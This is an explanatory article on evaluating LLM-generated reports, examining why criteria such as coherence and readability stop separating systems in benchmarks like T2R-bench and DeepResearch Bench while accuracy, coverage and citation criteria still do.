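# Why some quality criteria stop separating generated reports while others still do

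## What does it mean for a criterion to separate reports?

Language models write many kinds of reports, such as market analyses from tables of sales figures, digests of long contracts, and overviews of research questions. To compare the models or methods that produce these reports, called *systems*, researchers give every system the same tasks and ask a *judge*, either a person or another language model, to score each report on several aspects of quality. Each aspect, such as completeness, is a *criterion*.

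*T2R-bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a typical comparison of this kind. It tested 25 language models on 910 questions about 457 industrial tables, each calling for an article-length report. A model judge scored the reports on reasoning depth, human-like style, practicality, content completeness and logical coherence, and the paper used the average of these five scores as its measure of general quality. It left out some other criteria because the methods hardly differed on them.

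Model judges became common only recently. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used a model as judge. In 2025, 46% did, and the share using human evaluation had fallen to 43%.

A judge usually works from a *rubric*, a written set of criteria with instructions for scoring them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) says a rubric should state its criteria in words, relate them explicitly to one another, divide them into independent units, and word each so that different evaluators can check it and reach the same result.

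A criterion *separates* systems when their scores on it differ by more than noise. *Noise* is variation in scores that does not come from differences between the systems. The tasks may suit one system when another set would have favoured its rival. The judge may give a report 7 today and 8 tomorrow. Changing the judge can affect scores far more than rerunning the same one. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which scored chatbots on emotional support, different judges disagreed about fifteen times as much as one judge disagreed with itself on a second run. A ranking based on repeated runs of a single judge can therefore look much steadier than it is.

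A criterion can separate reports without separating the systems that wrote them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric's discriminative power by how well it distinguishes good responses from bad ones, regardless of who wrote them. Suppose that two systems each write fifty thorough reports and fifty thin ones. A completeness criterion could sort all two hundred correctly and still give the two systems the same average. The criterion would then not help a benchmark rank the two systems, even though the judge applied it perfectly.

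### Five criteria that recur

Evaluators use the names of criteria loosely. Yang and colleagues sorted the criteria in their papers into an existing taxonomy of 111 categories and had to add six more. The five criteria below therefore need working definitions, four of which come from the questions that Zhang and colleagues gave their judge.

*Logical coherence* means that each point builds on the one before it without gaps, and that the conclusions follow from the evidence. *Depth* means that the analysis goes past surface observations to causes and mechanisms. *Practicality* means that a reader could act on the recommendations and would benefit from doing so. *Completeness* means that the report covers what the task called for, with enough data and examples. For Zhang and colleagues, this includes both the current situation and future opportunities. They mention "linguistic standardization"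 without defining it, but *language standard* ordinarily means correct grammar, spelling and usage, in the register readers expect of a formal report.

A report can do well on some criteria and poorly on others, as one of Zhang and colleagues' samples shows. The model Qwen2.5-72B was asked to assess how efficiently two warehouse workers handled stock. Its report is clearly written and sensibly ordered, but the analysis has little depth. It concludes that one worker was more efficient at large volumes because that worker had handled larger volumes, and its advice to give that worker the big batches also confuses volume with efficiency. The report also gives the total stock received as 460 units, when the rows of the table add up to 469. None of the five criteria directly covers numerical accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues scored separately.

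### Scoring formats

Judges express their verdicts in three main formats. On a numerical scale, the judge picks a number for each criterion, often guided by descriptions of what the numbers mean. The T2R-bench scale runs from 0 to 10: a report that fully meets the requirements earns 10, a strong one with minor flaws 8 or 9, one with some shortcomings 6 or 7, one with noticeable flaws 4 or 5, and anything worse 3 or less. The descriptions affect how finely the scale can separate reports. If a judge finds every competent report "strong with minor flaws" and gives whole points, it can only score them 8 or 9.

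With a checklist, the judge answers yes or no to small questions, such as whether the report states the time period of its data, instead of grading by degree. The result for each question is a *pass rate*, the share of reports that get a yes. Chen and colleagues call such rubrics "atomic" and use "analytic" only for rubrics that score several dimensions separately. A percentage from a graded scale can look the same as a pass rate but mean something different. *RubricCraft* (2026), a study of automatic rubrics for spreadsheet work, converts the judge's grade from 0 to 4 into a percentage, so 85% means 85% of the highest grade, not that the model succeeded at 85% of the tasks.

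In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two reports side by side and picks the better one. This can separate reports that get the same score on a coarse scale. *SEAL* (2026) uses this approach on benchmarks where many systems receive the same result. A model judge runs the tied outputs through an elimination tournament and refines its checklist between rounds. Comparison can also be combined with other formats. In *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), a study of language models in online mental-health counselling, five counselling professionals and four AI systems sorted outputs into categories and then ranked them to tell apart models that performed similarly. Comparison alone doesn't show how good either report is, because one report wins even when both are bad.

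### High scores, equal scores and noisy scores

Readers of a results table often confuse three situations: all the scores are high, all the scores are alike, or the scores differ by less than the noise. The table below gives invented scores out of 10 for three systems. The noise column shows the largest gap to expect between two equally good systems from the choice of tasks and the judge's inconsistency.

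| Criterion | System A | System B | System C | Noise | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language standard | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 0.3 | No: high and alike |
| Logical coherence | 8.3 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 0.3 | Yes, although all are high |
| Depth | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 1.0 | No: the gaps lie within the noise |
| Practicality | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 | No, although no ceiling is near |
| Completeness | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 0.5 | Yes |

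Only language standard is a *saturated* criterion, one on which the systems score so high and so alike that it no longer separates them. Its scores may hide a *ceiling effect*, in which scores bunch at the top of the scale and any real differences there can't be measured. Coherence scores are also high, but the gaps between systems exceed the noise, so the ranking C, B, A holds. Practicality also fails to separate the systems, but at 4 out of 10. All three could be equally impractical, or the judge could be giving every report a 4 by default. In either case, extending the top of the scale would not separate them.

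Both kinds of tie occur in real data. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) had eight models summarise 445 contracts. On freedom from hallucination (invented content), every model's average rounded to the maximum of 1.00, and the averages spanned only 0.00225. On fact coverage, the share of a document's facts that its summary retains, six of the models scored between 0.14 and 0.17. These scores are far below the ceiling, but they aren't a sign of poor work, since a summary should leave out most facts. The other two models scored 0.06 and 0.20, so this criterion may still separate the extremes. Fahimi and colleagues caution that compressed scores do not show that the models are equally good, and this applies to any such tie.

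For whole benchmarks, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the two kinds of tie different names. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling, and stagnated when the models are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling. This distinction is hard to apply because a benchmark's true ceiling is rarely known. They use the best observed score instead, so leading models clustered at 40% also count as being at the ceiling. They acknowledge that their saturation index can be high when scores are low. Saturation and stagnation are easier to tell apart for a report criterion scored from 0 to 10, because the maximum score is known.

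The depth row is the most likely to mislead, because it looks like a ranking. System C leads A by 0.7, but a fresh set of tasks could reverse the order. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem among developers who use small models to predict which training data will suit a large one. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the small models' scores were steady but close together. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, their scores were well spread but unstable, with a single model's accuracy varying over a range of 1.7 percentage points near the end of its training. The ratio of the spread to this variation predicted whether a ranking of small models would hold for larger ones, but neither measure did so alone.

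A judge can easily be consistent without separating reports. *RubricCraft* tests separately whether a judge detects differences between fixed solutions and whether it reaches the same verdict when it grades the same work again. The judge that gives every report a 4 for practicality passes only the second test.

### What separation depends on

"Coherence no longer separates systems" means that a certain judge, using a certain rubric on certain tasks, found no difference beyond noise among certain systems. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, therefore ties saturation to a dated group of models and a stated protocol. If the judge, rubric, tasks or systems change, a criterion may start or stop separating systems.

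Whether a criterion separates reports depends partly on which systems are compared, and this factor is the easiest to overlook. In T2R-bench, the scores for general quality run from 72.8 to 89.6 out of 100 across the 25 models, but the top eight lie within 1.6 points of one another. The measure is therefore useful for choosing between a small old model and a large new one, but much less so for choosing among the leaders. General quality is an average of five criteria, so the leaders could still differ more on one of them. The same effect is well known in educational testing. Woodson, in *Classical Test Theory and Criterion-Referenced Scales*, explains that a test item's difficulty and its power to discriminate depend heavily on the sample of people who take it. For example, copy editors would all get full marks on a spelling test that separates eight-year-olds well.

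The choice of task matters as much. When Fahimi and colleagues asked five models to summarise single documents, their judge scored all five between 9.1 and 9.4 out of 10. When the models had to compress several related documents into 100 words, the scores fell to between 4.2 and 6.8. Part of this wider spread was spurious, because the judge compared each short summary with a much longer reference and treated details that the model had dropped to save space as if they lacked support. The top score also went to the model that most often broke the word limit. A criterion that separates systems very well can still have poor *validity*, which is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is named after.

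The evidence on rubrics and judges is more mixed. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026), a model judge compared medical answers with slightly damaged copies. The judge declared many ties without a rubric and separated the pairs better with one, although it still picked the intact answer less than 40% of the time. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a case where the rubric made no difference. Six writers' essays scored within 0.04 of one another whether the judges had a rubric with 26 levels, only an answer key, or nothing. Other questions in the same study separated the writers, and still did after the researchers removed the detailed criteria and left only the official answer.

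A better rubric also needs a judge that can use it. Huang and colleagues rewrote a rubric so that judges could count features instead of relying on impressions. Disagreement among strong judges fell by 85%, but the scores from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, barely changed. So when a criterion gives reports similar scores, the remedy may be a sharper rubric, a stronger judge or harder tasks, or nothing may need fixing. The scores alone don't show which of these applies.

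### Ranking, certifying and diagnosing

Whether a flat row is a problem depends on what the evaluation is for. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced in January 2026, begins its practices with defining the evaluation's objectives, before choosing a benchmark. For reports, the common objectives are to rank systems, certify that they meet a minimum, and diagnose their faults.

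A criterion can help rank systems only if it separates their scores. If every system scores 9.6 on language standard, the criterion adds the same amount to every total and leaves the order unchanged. If the scores differ only by noise, including them in an average may even make the ranking worse by adding that noise to it.

Certification compares each system with a fixed level instead of with its rivals. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) frames it as a statistical test of whether a model reaches a level of reliability the user specifies. The result is useful even if every system passes. A company that publishes reports under its own name wants to know that the grammar is sound, even if that does little to help it choose a supplier. It can keep language standard as a *threshold criterion*, a minimum that every report must meet but that does not affect the ranking.

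A threshold criterion may show no variation in scores among this year's systems, but it must be able to fail a bad report. If the judge also gives 9.6 to a report with scrambled grammar, a passing score is not evidence of good grammar. Educational testers have debated whether scores need to vary. Norm-referenced tests compare a person with other people, while criterion-referenced tests compare a person with a stated standard, and some testers held that only norm-referenced tests need variation. Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, rejected this position because it judges an item by the statistics of one sample. The same objection applies to report criteria.

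A criterion on which all systems tie can still be the most informative one for diagnosis, which means finding where a given system is weak. In the table above, all three systems score 4 out of 10 on practicality, which doesn't help rank them but does show their developers what to work on. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of essays by language learners, argues that measures based on ranking learners against one another can miss the pattern of strengths and weaknesses in a single learner's work. Averages can also hide this pattern. Huang and colleagues scored two successive OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on nine criteria using a ten-point scale. The newer model's average was only 0.32 points lower, but its score for knowing when not to give advice was 2.44 points lower. A short instruction to listen instead of solving the problem raised that score by 3.46 points,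 above the older model's usual level.

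## What did T2R-bench find when it set criteria aside?

Zhang and colleagues, from China Telecom's AI institute and Chongqing University, released T2R-bench in August 2025 and presented it that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They explain in a short appendix why they left some criteria out. Their explanation is hard to assess by itself, but the benchmark's design and published scores make it easier.

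The 457 tables, 252 in Chinese and 205 in English, come from public sources such as statistical offices, city data portals and industry associations. T2R-bench reports results for four types: single tables, groups of related tables, tables with complex structures such as merged cells, and extremely large tables with more than 50,000 cells. Only 38 tables are extremely large, but they average 11.9 million cells, far more than the tested models could read at once. Each of the 910 questions asks for a report on one theme, such as the trend in hospital bed use between 2014 and 2022.

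### How the three scores work

The accuracy score checks a report's figures against the table. A program finds the sentences that contain numbers, and a language model turns them into questions. For example, the statement that a dealer sold 20 Accords in July becomes a question about how many it sold that month. Three coding models then write programs to work out the answer from the original file. If at least two of them agree, another model rates from 0 to 1 how well the report's figures match their answer. Otherwise the claim doesn't count toward the score.

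The coverage score compares the report with a list of key points that it should contain. To make the lists, three language models drafted reports, GPT-4o extracted key points from the drafts, and human annotators corrected them. The final lists average 4.75 points per question. A similarity measure, BERTScore, compares every key point with every group of sentences in the report. Dividing each similarity by the total of all of them gives a set of joint probabilities, from which the score follows:

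coverage = *I*(*K*; *S*) / *H*(*K*)

Here *I*(*K*; *S*) is the mutual information between the key points and the sentences, or how much knowing the sentence narrows down which key point it matches. *H*(*K*) is the entropy of the key points, which is the maximum possible mutual information. With two key points and two sentences, coverage is about 0.53 if each sentence has a similarity of 0.9 to a different key point and 0.1 to the other. If all four similarities are equal, coverage is 0. Halving all the similarities would not change the result, so a coverage score of 45 out of 100 does not mean that a report contains 45% of the key points.

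The general score is the average of the model judge's ratings on five criteria, converted from a 10-point to a 100-point scale. The criteria are coherence, depth, practicality, completeness and human-like style, meaning the report reads like natural human writing instead of mechanical output. The judge receives only the question and the report. A model's overall result is the average of its accuracy, coverage and general scores.

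For most models, the published accuracy score is the plain average of the scores for the four table types, so the 38 extremely large tables carry a quarter of the weight even though they make up only 8% of the collection.

### The explanation in the appendix

In Appendix C.2, Zhang and colleagues list criteria that earlier evaluations of long texts have used: relevance, logical coherence, clarity, human-like style, innovation and structural rationality. They write that some criteria, "such as linguistic standardization and logical coherence", showed no significant difference across methods, so they concentrated on criteria that can distinguish the quality of different reports.

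T2R-bench gives no scores or statistical test to support this claim, and it doesn't name the methods compared. "Significant" could mean statistically significant or just noticeable. The two criteria it names are only examples, so others may also have failed to show a difference. Relevance, clarity, innovation and structural rationality are absent from the final five criteria, and the paper doesn't explain why. It also draws conclusions about differences between reports from differences between methods, which are not the same thing.

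A more obvious problem is that T2R-bench kept logical coherence among its five criteria, which the paper elsewhere describes as the ones that distinguish report quality most effectively. The contradiction may be a slip. They may have meant to name another criterion, or changed the list without updating the sentence. Or coherence may have failed to separate reports as earlier evaluations defined it, and they kept a more precise version. Their judge has to look for specific faults, such as sudden jumps between topics, and this might reveal differences that a general impression would miss.

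They may also have tested the criteria on a few similar models before running all 25, so coherence could have failed to separate the models in the trial but separated them in the final comparison. Or they may have kept it because a report needs to be coherent, regardless of how much the criterion helps rank models. The paper doesn't give enough information to choose between these explanations.

The published results include only the average of the five criteria, so they can't show whether coherence was flat. If every model had received the same coherence score, including it in the average would not have changed the models' order, but it would have shrunk the gaps between them to four-fifths of what the other four criteria would give. The general scores span 16.8 points across the 25 models, so in that case the average of the other four criteria would have spanned 21.0.

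The claim about linguistic standardization is plausible for the leading models, which rarely make grammatical mistakes, but it is less obvious for a bilingual benchmark that includes some much weaker models. Zhang and colleagues compared five models on the two languages, and Llama3.3-70B averaged 53.24 on English tables and 48.26 on Chinese ones. These averages combine all three scores, so the gap may not come from worse Chinese prose. Separate language scores would have shown whether it does.

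### How far apart the models are

The best models have similar general scores, but their accuracy and coverage scores vary more. The table below gives the gap between the highest and lowest score in each group. These gaps, and the other sums and averages in the rest of this discussion, were calculated from the published results and do not appear in the paper.

| Models compared | Accuracy | Coverage | General quality |
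|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 16.8 |
| Ten best on each score | 5.9 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| Eight best on each score | 4.4 | 4.2 | 1.6 |

In T2R-bench, general quality still separates models across the full set of 25, where the general score has nearly as wide a range as accuracy and coverage. Among the ten best models, its range falls to 2.5 points, less than half the range for accuracy. The range for coverage depends heavily on where the list ends, because coverage drops by more than four points between the eighth and ninth models. But the general score has the narrowest range whether the list ends before or after that drop.

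The leaders may still differ in quality despite the narrow range. A point means something different on each of the three scores, and 2.5 points of general quality is a quarter of a point on the judge's original scale. Zhang and colleagues do not report how noisy the scores are, but with 910 questions behind each model's results, a difference of this size could be real.

The general quality score still has less influence on the order of the best models. DeepSeek-R1, which came first overall with 62.71, beats Llama3.3-70B by 36.6 points when the scores for accuracy, coverage and general quality are added together. General quality accounts for 11.4 of those points, or 31%. DeepSeek-R1 leads GPT-4o by 8.2 points, and general quality accounts for only 0.8 of them, or 10%, so accuracy and coverage would be far more useful for choosing between those two models.

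The general score also rose least in a more recent test. Lin, Liu and Tang (2026), in *Structured Composition of Verifiable Atomic Insights for Table-to-Report Generation*, ran GPT-5.5 on T2R-bench, both alone and within a system that uses database queries to establish individual facts before combining them into conclusions. The system raised the average of the three scores from 64.61 to 83.5. Accuracy rose by 26.48 points and coverage by 23.98, so general quality must have risen by only about 6 points.

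The smaller rise in general scores does not necessarily mean a smaller improvement. The leading models of 2025 already had general scores close to 90, so they could gain only about 10 more points. Their accuracy and coverage scores had much more room to rise. Lin and colleagues also used 150 of the tables to develop their system and tested it on the rest, so their results are not directly comparable with the original ones.

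### What happens with very large tables

The limits of the general score are clearest in a comparison of the same models on single tables and extremely large ones. The table below gives the published scores for four models and the average for all 25, with the single-table score first in each cell.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | General quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.58 → 28.43 | 60.64 → 21.05 | 90.18 → 89.62 |
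| GPT-4o | 73.35 → 27.69 | 54.91 → 16.83 | 87.82 → 89.26 |
| Moonshot-V1-32K | 60.25 → 19.33 | 46.55 → 15.21 | 84.36 → 88.54 |
| Mistral-Large | 59.15 → 15.27 | 51.36 → 11.24 | 86.23 → 72.32 |
| Average of all 25 | 61.4 → 21.8 | 48.0 → 14.1 | 84.8 → 82.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 scores 46 points lower on accuracy and 40 lower on coverage with extremely large tables than with single ones, but only 0.6 lower on general quality. GPT-4o's accuracy falls by more than half, while its general quality score rises by 1.4 points. In all, eight of the 25 models score higher on general quality with the extremely large tables. Zhang and colleagues write that all models do substantially worse on these tables "across all evaluation criteria", but in their results this is true only of accuracy and coverage, not of general quality.

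The general score does respond to some failures. Mistral-Large lost 13.9 points, and three 70-billion-parameter models from the Llama family lost between 8.4 and 10.6. Their reports may have become worse in ways a reader could notice without the data, although the paper doesn't examine why these four fell so far. The other 21 models rose or fell by less than 4.2 points.

The scores probably stay steady because the judge is given only the report and the question, not the table. When a table was too long for a model, Zhang and colleagues cut it off at the model's limit, and the model wrote its report from what remained. In one of their case studies, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about income levels around the world using "verified data from 102 countries", but the full table covered 217. Nothing in the report would make a reader doubt the figure of 102. The judge can check whether the report discusses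 the current situation and future opportunities, as the completeness criterion requires, but it can't detect that 115 countries are missing.

The instructions for writing the reports make such gaps even harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues told every model to adjust its analysis if the data were incomplete, "rather than mentioning 'insufficient data.'" A model would therefore have broken this rule if it had warned readers about the missing countries instead of confidently analysing the remaining 102.

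For some criteria, a steady score may be correct, since a report based on half a table can be as coherent and human-sounding as one based on the whole. A steady score is harder to defend for completeness, or for practicality when the recommendations are based only on the top part of the file that fit. The published average does not show which of the five criteria held steady. The judge also scored all five in one response, so a good impression of the writing could have raised the other scores, though that depends on how far the criteria measure different things.

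The accuracy score avoids this problem because the coding models work from the original file. But it leaves out every claim on which fewer than two coding models agree, so a model being evaluated can make many claims that don't affect its score.

### Instructions that match the criteria

Zhang and colleagues gave all 25 models the same writing instructions to make the comparison fair. These instructions overlap heavily with the criteria, with close counterparts to coherence, practicality, human-like style and completeness. The researchers told the models to use a clear structure that connects the problem logically to the conclusions and recommendations, and to write simply enough for non-specialists. They also told them to give specific suggestions to support decisions, vary their wording to keep the reader interested, and produce a complete, well-structured report of at least 1,000 words.

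If the models really did score about the same on coherence, the explicit instructions to be coherent may be part of the reason. They could have narrowed the gaps by helping weaker models more than strong ones, which might organise a report well without being told. They could also have widened the gaps if the weaker models were worse at following them. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison without the instructions, so the direction of the effect is unknown. Their finding about coherence comes from models told to be coherent, and it may not hold for reports requested in a single sentence.

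### The comparison with human ratings

To test their automatic scores, Zhang and colleagues selected 50 questions covering all four table types. Six experts wrote reports, and six other people rated these along with reports from five of the models. The raters agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and their ratings correlated strongly with the automatic scores, at 0.908. The human-written reports received 89.32 on the automatic scores and 96.52 from the raters, compared with 62.71 and 65.58 for the best model.

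This agreement is good evidence that the overall result can distinguish strong reports from weak ones, but it is much weaker evidence for the general score and no evidence for any single criterion. The raters judged accuracy, coverage and general quality, but the paper compares only the average of the three with the automatic result. Four of the five models have general scores within 0.9 points of one another, so the agreement could come almost entirely from accuracy and coverage, even if the general score were unrelated to human judgment.

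For all five models, the automatic scores in this comparison match those for the full benchmark to two decimal places, so it seems that the automatic scores cover all 910 questions and the human ratings only 50. A small arithmetic error also affects a close ranking. GPT-4o is listed with an average of 59.29, just below Qwen2.5-72B at 59.59, but its three published scores average 59.99. The corrected average puts GPT-4o ahead, as the human raters did, and the automatic scores and the raters then rank all five models in the same order.

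The newer *MM-ReportBench* (Lin and Tang, 2026) comes closer to testing each criterion separately. It adapts T2R-bench's accuracy and coverage measures for reports that contain charts, and replaces the single general score with separate ratings for qualities such as structural completeness and novelty. The novelty rating includes whether an insight is correct, non-trivial and useful for action. Six business analysts rated 100 reports on the same dimensions, and their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.82 to 0.94. The judge can therefore be checked one dimension at a time, but the benchmark has no separate rating for grammar or logical coherence, the two criteria that Zhang and colleagues said were flat.

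## Which criteria separate systems in recent report benchmarks?

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, several teams have published a separate score for each criterion. Their results provide a test of the common expectation that current systems all write well and differ mainly in substance.

### From summaries to reports

This expectation predates long generated reports. In *SummEval* (2020), Fabbri and colleagues compared systems that summarise news articles. According to *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (2021), three experts rated 1,700 summaries, which 17 systems had written for the same 100 articles. The experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on fluency (the quality of individual sentences), consistency (agreement with the facts in the article), coherence (how well the sentences fit together) and relevance (the choice of important content). Most systems averaged close to 5 for fluency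 and consistency, although a few weaker ones scored much lower. Scores for coherence and relevance varied more.

The systems' design partly explains this. Three of them extracted sentences from the article, and a fourth took its first three sentences. A copied sentence is normally grammatical and true to its source, so these systems could hardly lose points on fluency or consistency. They could still choose the wrong sentences or leave awkward jumps between them.

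Since then, consistency has changed the most. Many recent benchmarks test *deep research* systems, which search the web for sources and combine what they find into a long report. Such a system can misread a page or cite one that doesn't support its claim. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the pages cited by 16 systems supported the statements attached to them. The share of supported statements ranged from 39% to 94%. Even among the four dedicated deep research systems, it ranged from 78% to 90%.

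### How three benchmarks score reports

DeepResearch Bench contains 100 tasks from 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. A model judge scores the reports on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. For each task, it sets weights for these four criteria and writes more specific criteria under each. It then scores the report alongside a reference report on the same task, written by Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research, and a formula turns the two results into a relative score:

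relative score = 100 × *T* / (*T* + *R*)

Here *T* is the judge's score for the report being tested and *R* is its score for the reference, so a report that matches the reference's score gets 50. Du and colleagues chose this method because judges that saw one report at a time tended to give uniformly high scores. The reference seems to help, since the judge agreed with human experts on 71.3% of comparisons between two reports with it and 66.6% without it.

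However, the formula also compresses differences. Suppose the reference scores 8 out of 10. A report that scores 6 gets a relative score of 42.9, one that scores 9 gets 52.9, and a perfect report gets 55.6. The gap between 8 and 10 would be 20 points on an ordinary 100-point scale, but here it is only 5.6. If the reference scores 9, even a perfect report gets only 52.6. So when the reference is already excellent on a criterion, reports that match or beat it get nearly the same relative score.

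Du and colleagues acknowledge that the leading scores are close together, and liken the difference between 45 and 50 to that between 90 and 100 on a human scale. The real difference is larger, because a report with a relative score of *s* earned *s* / (100 − *s*) times as much as the reference, so a report with 45 earned only about 82% of the reference's score. Averaging also narrows the range. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, point out that these scores are comparative and combine several criteria. When they selected closely matched reports, they allowed gaps of up to 10 points on DeepResearch Bench but up to 30 on a benchmark with a few weighted items per task.

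*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) replaced the relative score with a checklist of 9,430 yes-or-no items across 132 tasks. The items are based on articles by experts and cover information recall, analysis and presentation. A report passes an item only if it contains the required fact or inference, and any required number has to match. The overall score is the share of items passed on each task, averaged across tasks. In January 2026, even the strongest systems passed fewer than half of the items. The leaderboard run by the AI evaluation company Mercor now lists a best score of 56.1% on a 130-task version.

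*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also used a checklist, but gave its items different weights. People with technical backgrounds wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 prompts, covering explicit requirements, implicit requirements, synthesis, use of references, communication and instruction-following. An implicit requirement is something the user didn't ask for but a well-informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Weights run from −5 to 5 and are negative for faults. The judge gives each criterion a verdict of 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it partly satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't. The report's score is the sum of each verdict times its weight, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

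For example, suppose three desirable features have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a serious error has a weight of −4. A report that fully satisfies the first feature, partly satisfies the second and misses the third earns 6.5 out of 10, or 65%. If it also makes the error, its score drops to 25%.

Sharma and colleagues tried counting partial success as failure. Agreement between judges and humans rose from about 0.55 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because it is easier to agree on two options than on three. The simpler verdicts separated the three systems at least as well, with the gap between the best and worst growing slightly from 11.1 to 12.8 percentage points.

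### The same four systems on four tests

These scoring methods are hard to compare when each benchmark tests different systems. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026) gives results for the same four systems on all three benchmarks and an in-house test. The systems are Meituan's own and the deep research products of Google (using Gemini 3.7 Flash), OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 5). The spans in the table below, calculated from the published scores, are the gaps between the best and worst system on each criterion, first for all four systems and then without Gemini, which scores lowest on 13 of the 16 criteria.

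| Test and criterion | Lowest to highest score | Span, all four | Span without Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepResearch Bench** | | | |
| Comprehensiveness | 49.5–56.2 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Insight | 50.7–56.5 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Instruction-following | 50.9–55.2 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Readability | 49.3–51.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| **DeepResearch Bench II** | | | |
| Information recall | 41.8–46.4 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Analysis | 51.2–60.7 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
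| Presentation | 81.0–87.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| **ResearchRubrics** | | | |
| Explicit requirements | 76.4–87.0 | 10.6 | 7.3 |
| Implicit requirements | 60.3–79.5 | 19.3 | 9.2 |
| Synthesis | 60.4–78.9 | 18.5 | 9.8 |
| Citation quality | 32.7–67.3 | 34.6 | 2.8 |
| Instruction-following | 62.4–74.5 | 12.1 | 8.2 |
| Communication | 53.3–64.2 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| **In-house test** | | | |
| Content | 71.7–87.1 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
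| Analysis | 18.6–70.7 | 52.1 | 26.7 |
| Presentation | 21.4–74.6 | 53.3 | 21.7 |

As expected, readability separates the systems least on DeepResearch Bench. The scoring formula compresses the scale, but it applies to all four criteria, so it does not explain this result. Approximately reversing the formula gives scores from 3% below the reference to 6% above it on readability, and from 2% below to 28% above on comprehensiveness.

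On DeepResearch Bench II, the systems score far higher on presentation than on any other criterion, but their presentation scores span a wider range than their information recall scores. On the in-house test, presentation scores have the widest range. High presentation scores therefore don't guarantee that the systems present reports equally well.

On ResearchRubrics, citation quality has the widest range of scores, but only because of Gemini, which scores 32.7 while the other three systems score between 64.4 and 67.3. Without Gemini, citation quality has the narrowest range, and communication, the criterion for clear writing, has the widest. Someone choosing among the other three would learn more from their communication scores than from their citation scores.

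The LongCat team says that these scores do not establish statistical significance. The number of scored reports also varies between systems, and the team took Claude's overall ResearchRubrics result from an outside source without complete scores for each task. The in-house results need the most caution because the same team built both the test and one of the competing systems, and its report describes each criterion in only a few words.

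The order of the systems is some evidence that the differences aren't just noise. OpenAI's product came first on readability, communication and both presentation criteria, even though readability scores spanned only 2.2 points. LongCat's system came first on insight, synthesis and both analysis criteria. If the orders were random and independent, the same system would come first on all four criteria in a given group only one time in 64. The results aren't fully independent, since GPT-5.5 judged both versions of DeepResearch Bench and may favour the style of another OpenAI model. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged ResearchRubrics, also put OpenAI's product first on communication.

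Presentation determined the winner of the in-house test. LongCat led OpenAI's product by 0.01 points on content and about 4 on analysis, but OpenAI's product led by almost 22 points on presentation and won overall, 76.6 to 76.0. Presentation affects the overall score much less on DeepResearch Bench II. Claude trailed OpenAI's product there by 6 points on presentation and 1 on analysis, but still finished a point ahead overall because it recalled more information.

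### How the pattern changes among the leaders

The LongCat comparison includes only four systems. DeepResearch Bench has results for larger groups, which show how the spans change as the weaker systems drop out. The table below compares the 16 systems Du and colleagues evaluated in 2025 with 14 on the official leaderboard in September 2026, and with the top five of those 14. The judge was Gemini-2.5-Pro in 2025 and GPT-5.5 in 2026, so the useful comparison is between criteria within each row.

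| Systems compared | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Instruction-following | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 systems, 2025 | 23.7 | 27.8 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| 14 systems, September 2026 | 16.7 | 19.0 | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| Top five, September 2026 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

In both large groups, comprehensiveness and insight separate the systems much more than readability does. Among the top five, readability has the widest spread. The gaps on all four criteria are small and could be noise, but they are no reason to drop readability first when comparing the leaders. The weaker systems in the large groups wrote reports that were both thin and less readable, and they lost more points for thinness. Without them, the leaders differ by about the same amount on all four criteria.

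Five older systems on DeepResearch Bench II also break the pattern, since presentation separated them most even though they scored highest on it. In the leaderboard results that the LongCat team reproduced, their presentation scores ranged from 71.5 to 84.9, a span of 13.4 points, compared with 12.9 for analysis and 8.9 for information recall.

### Wording, structure and usable files

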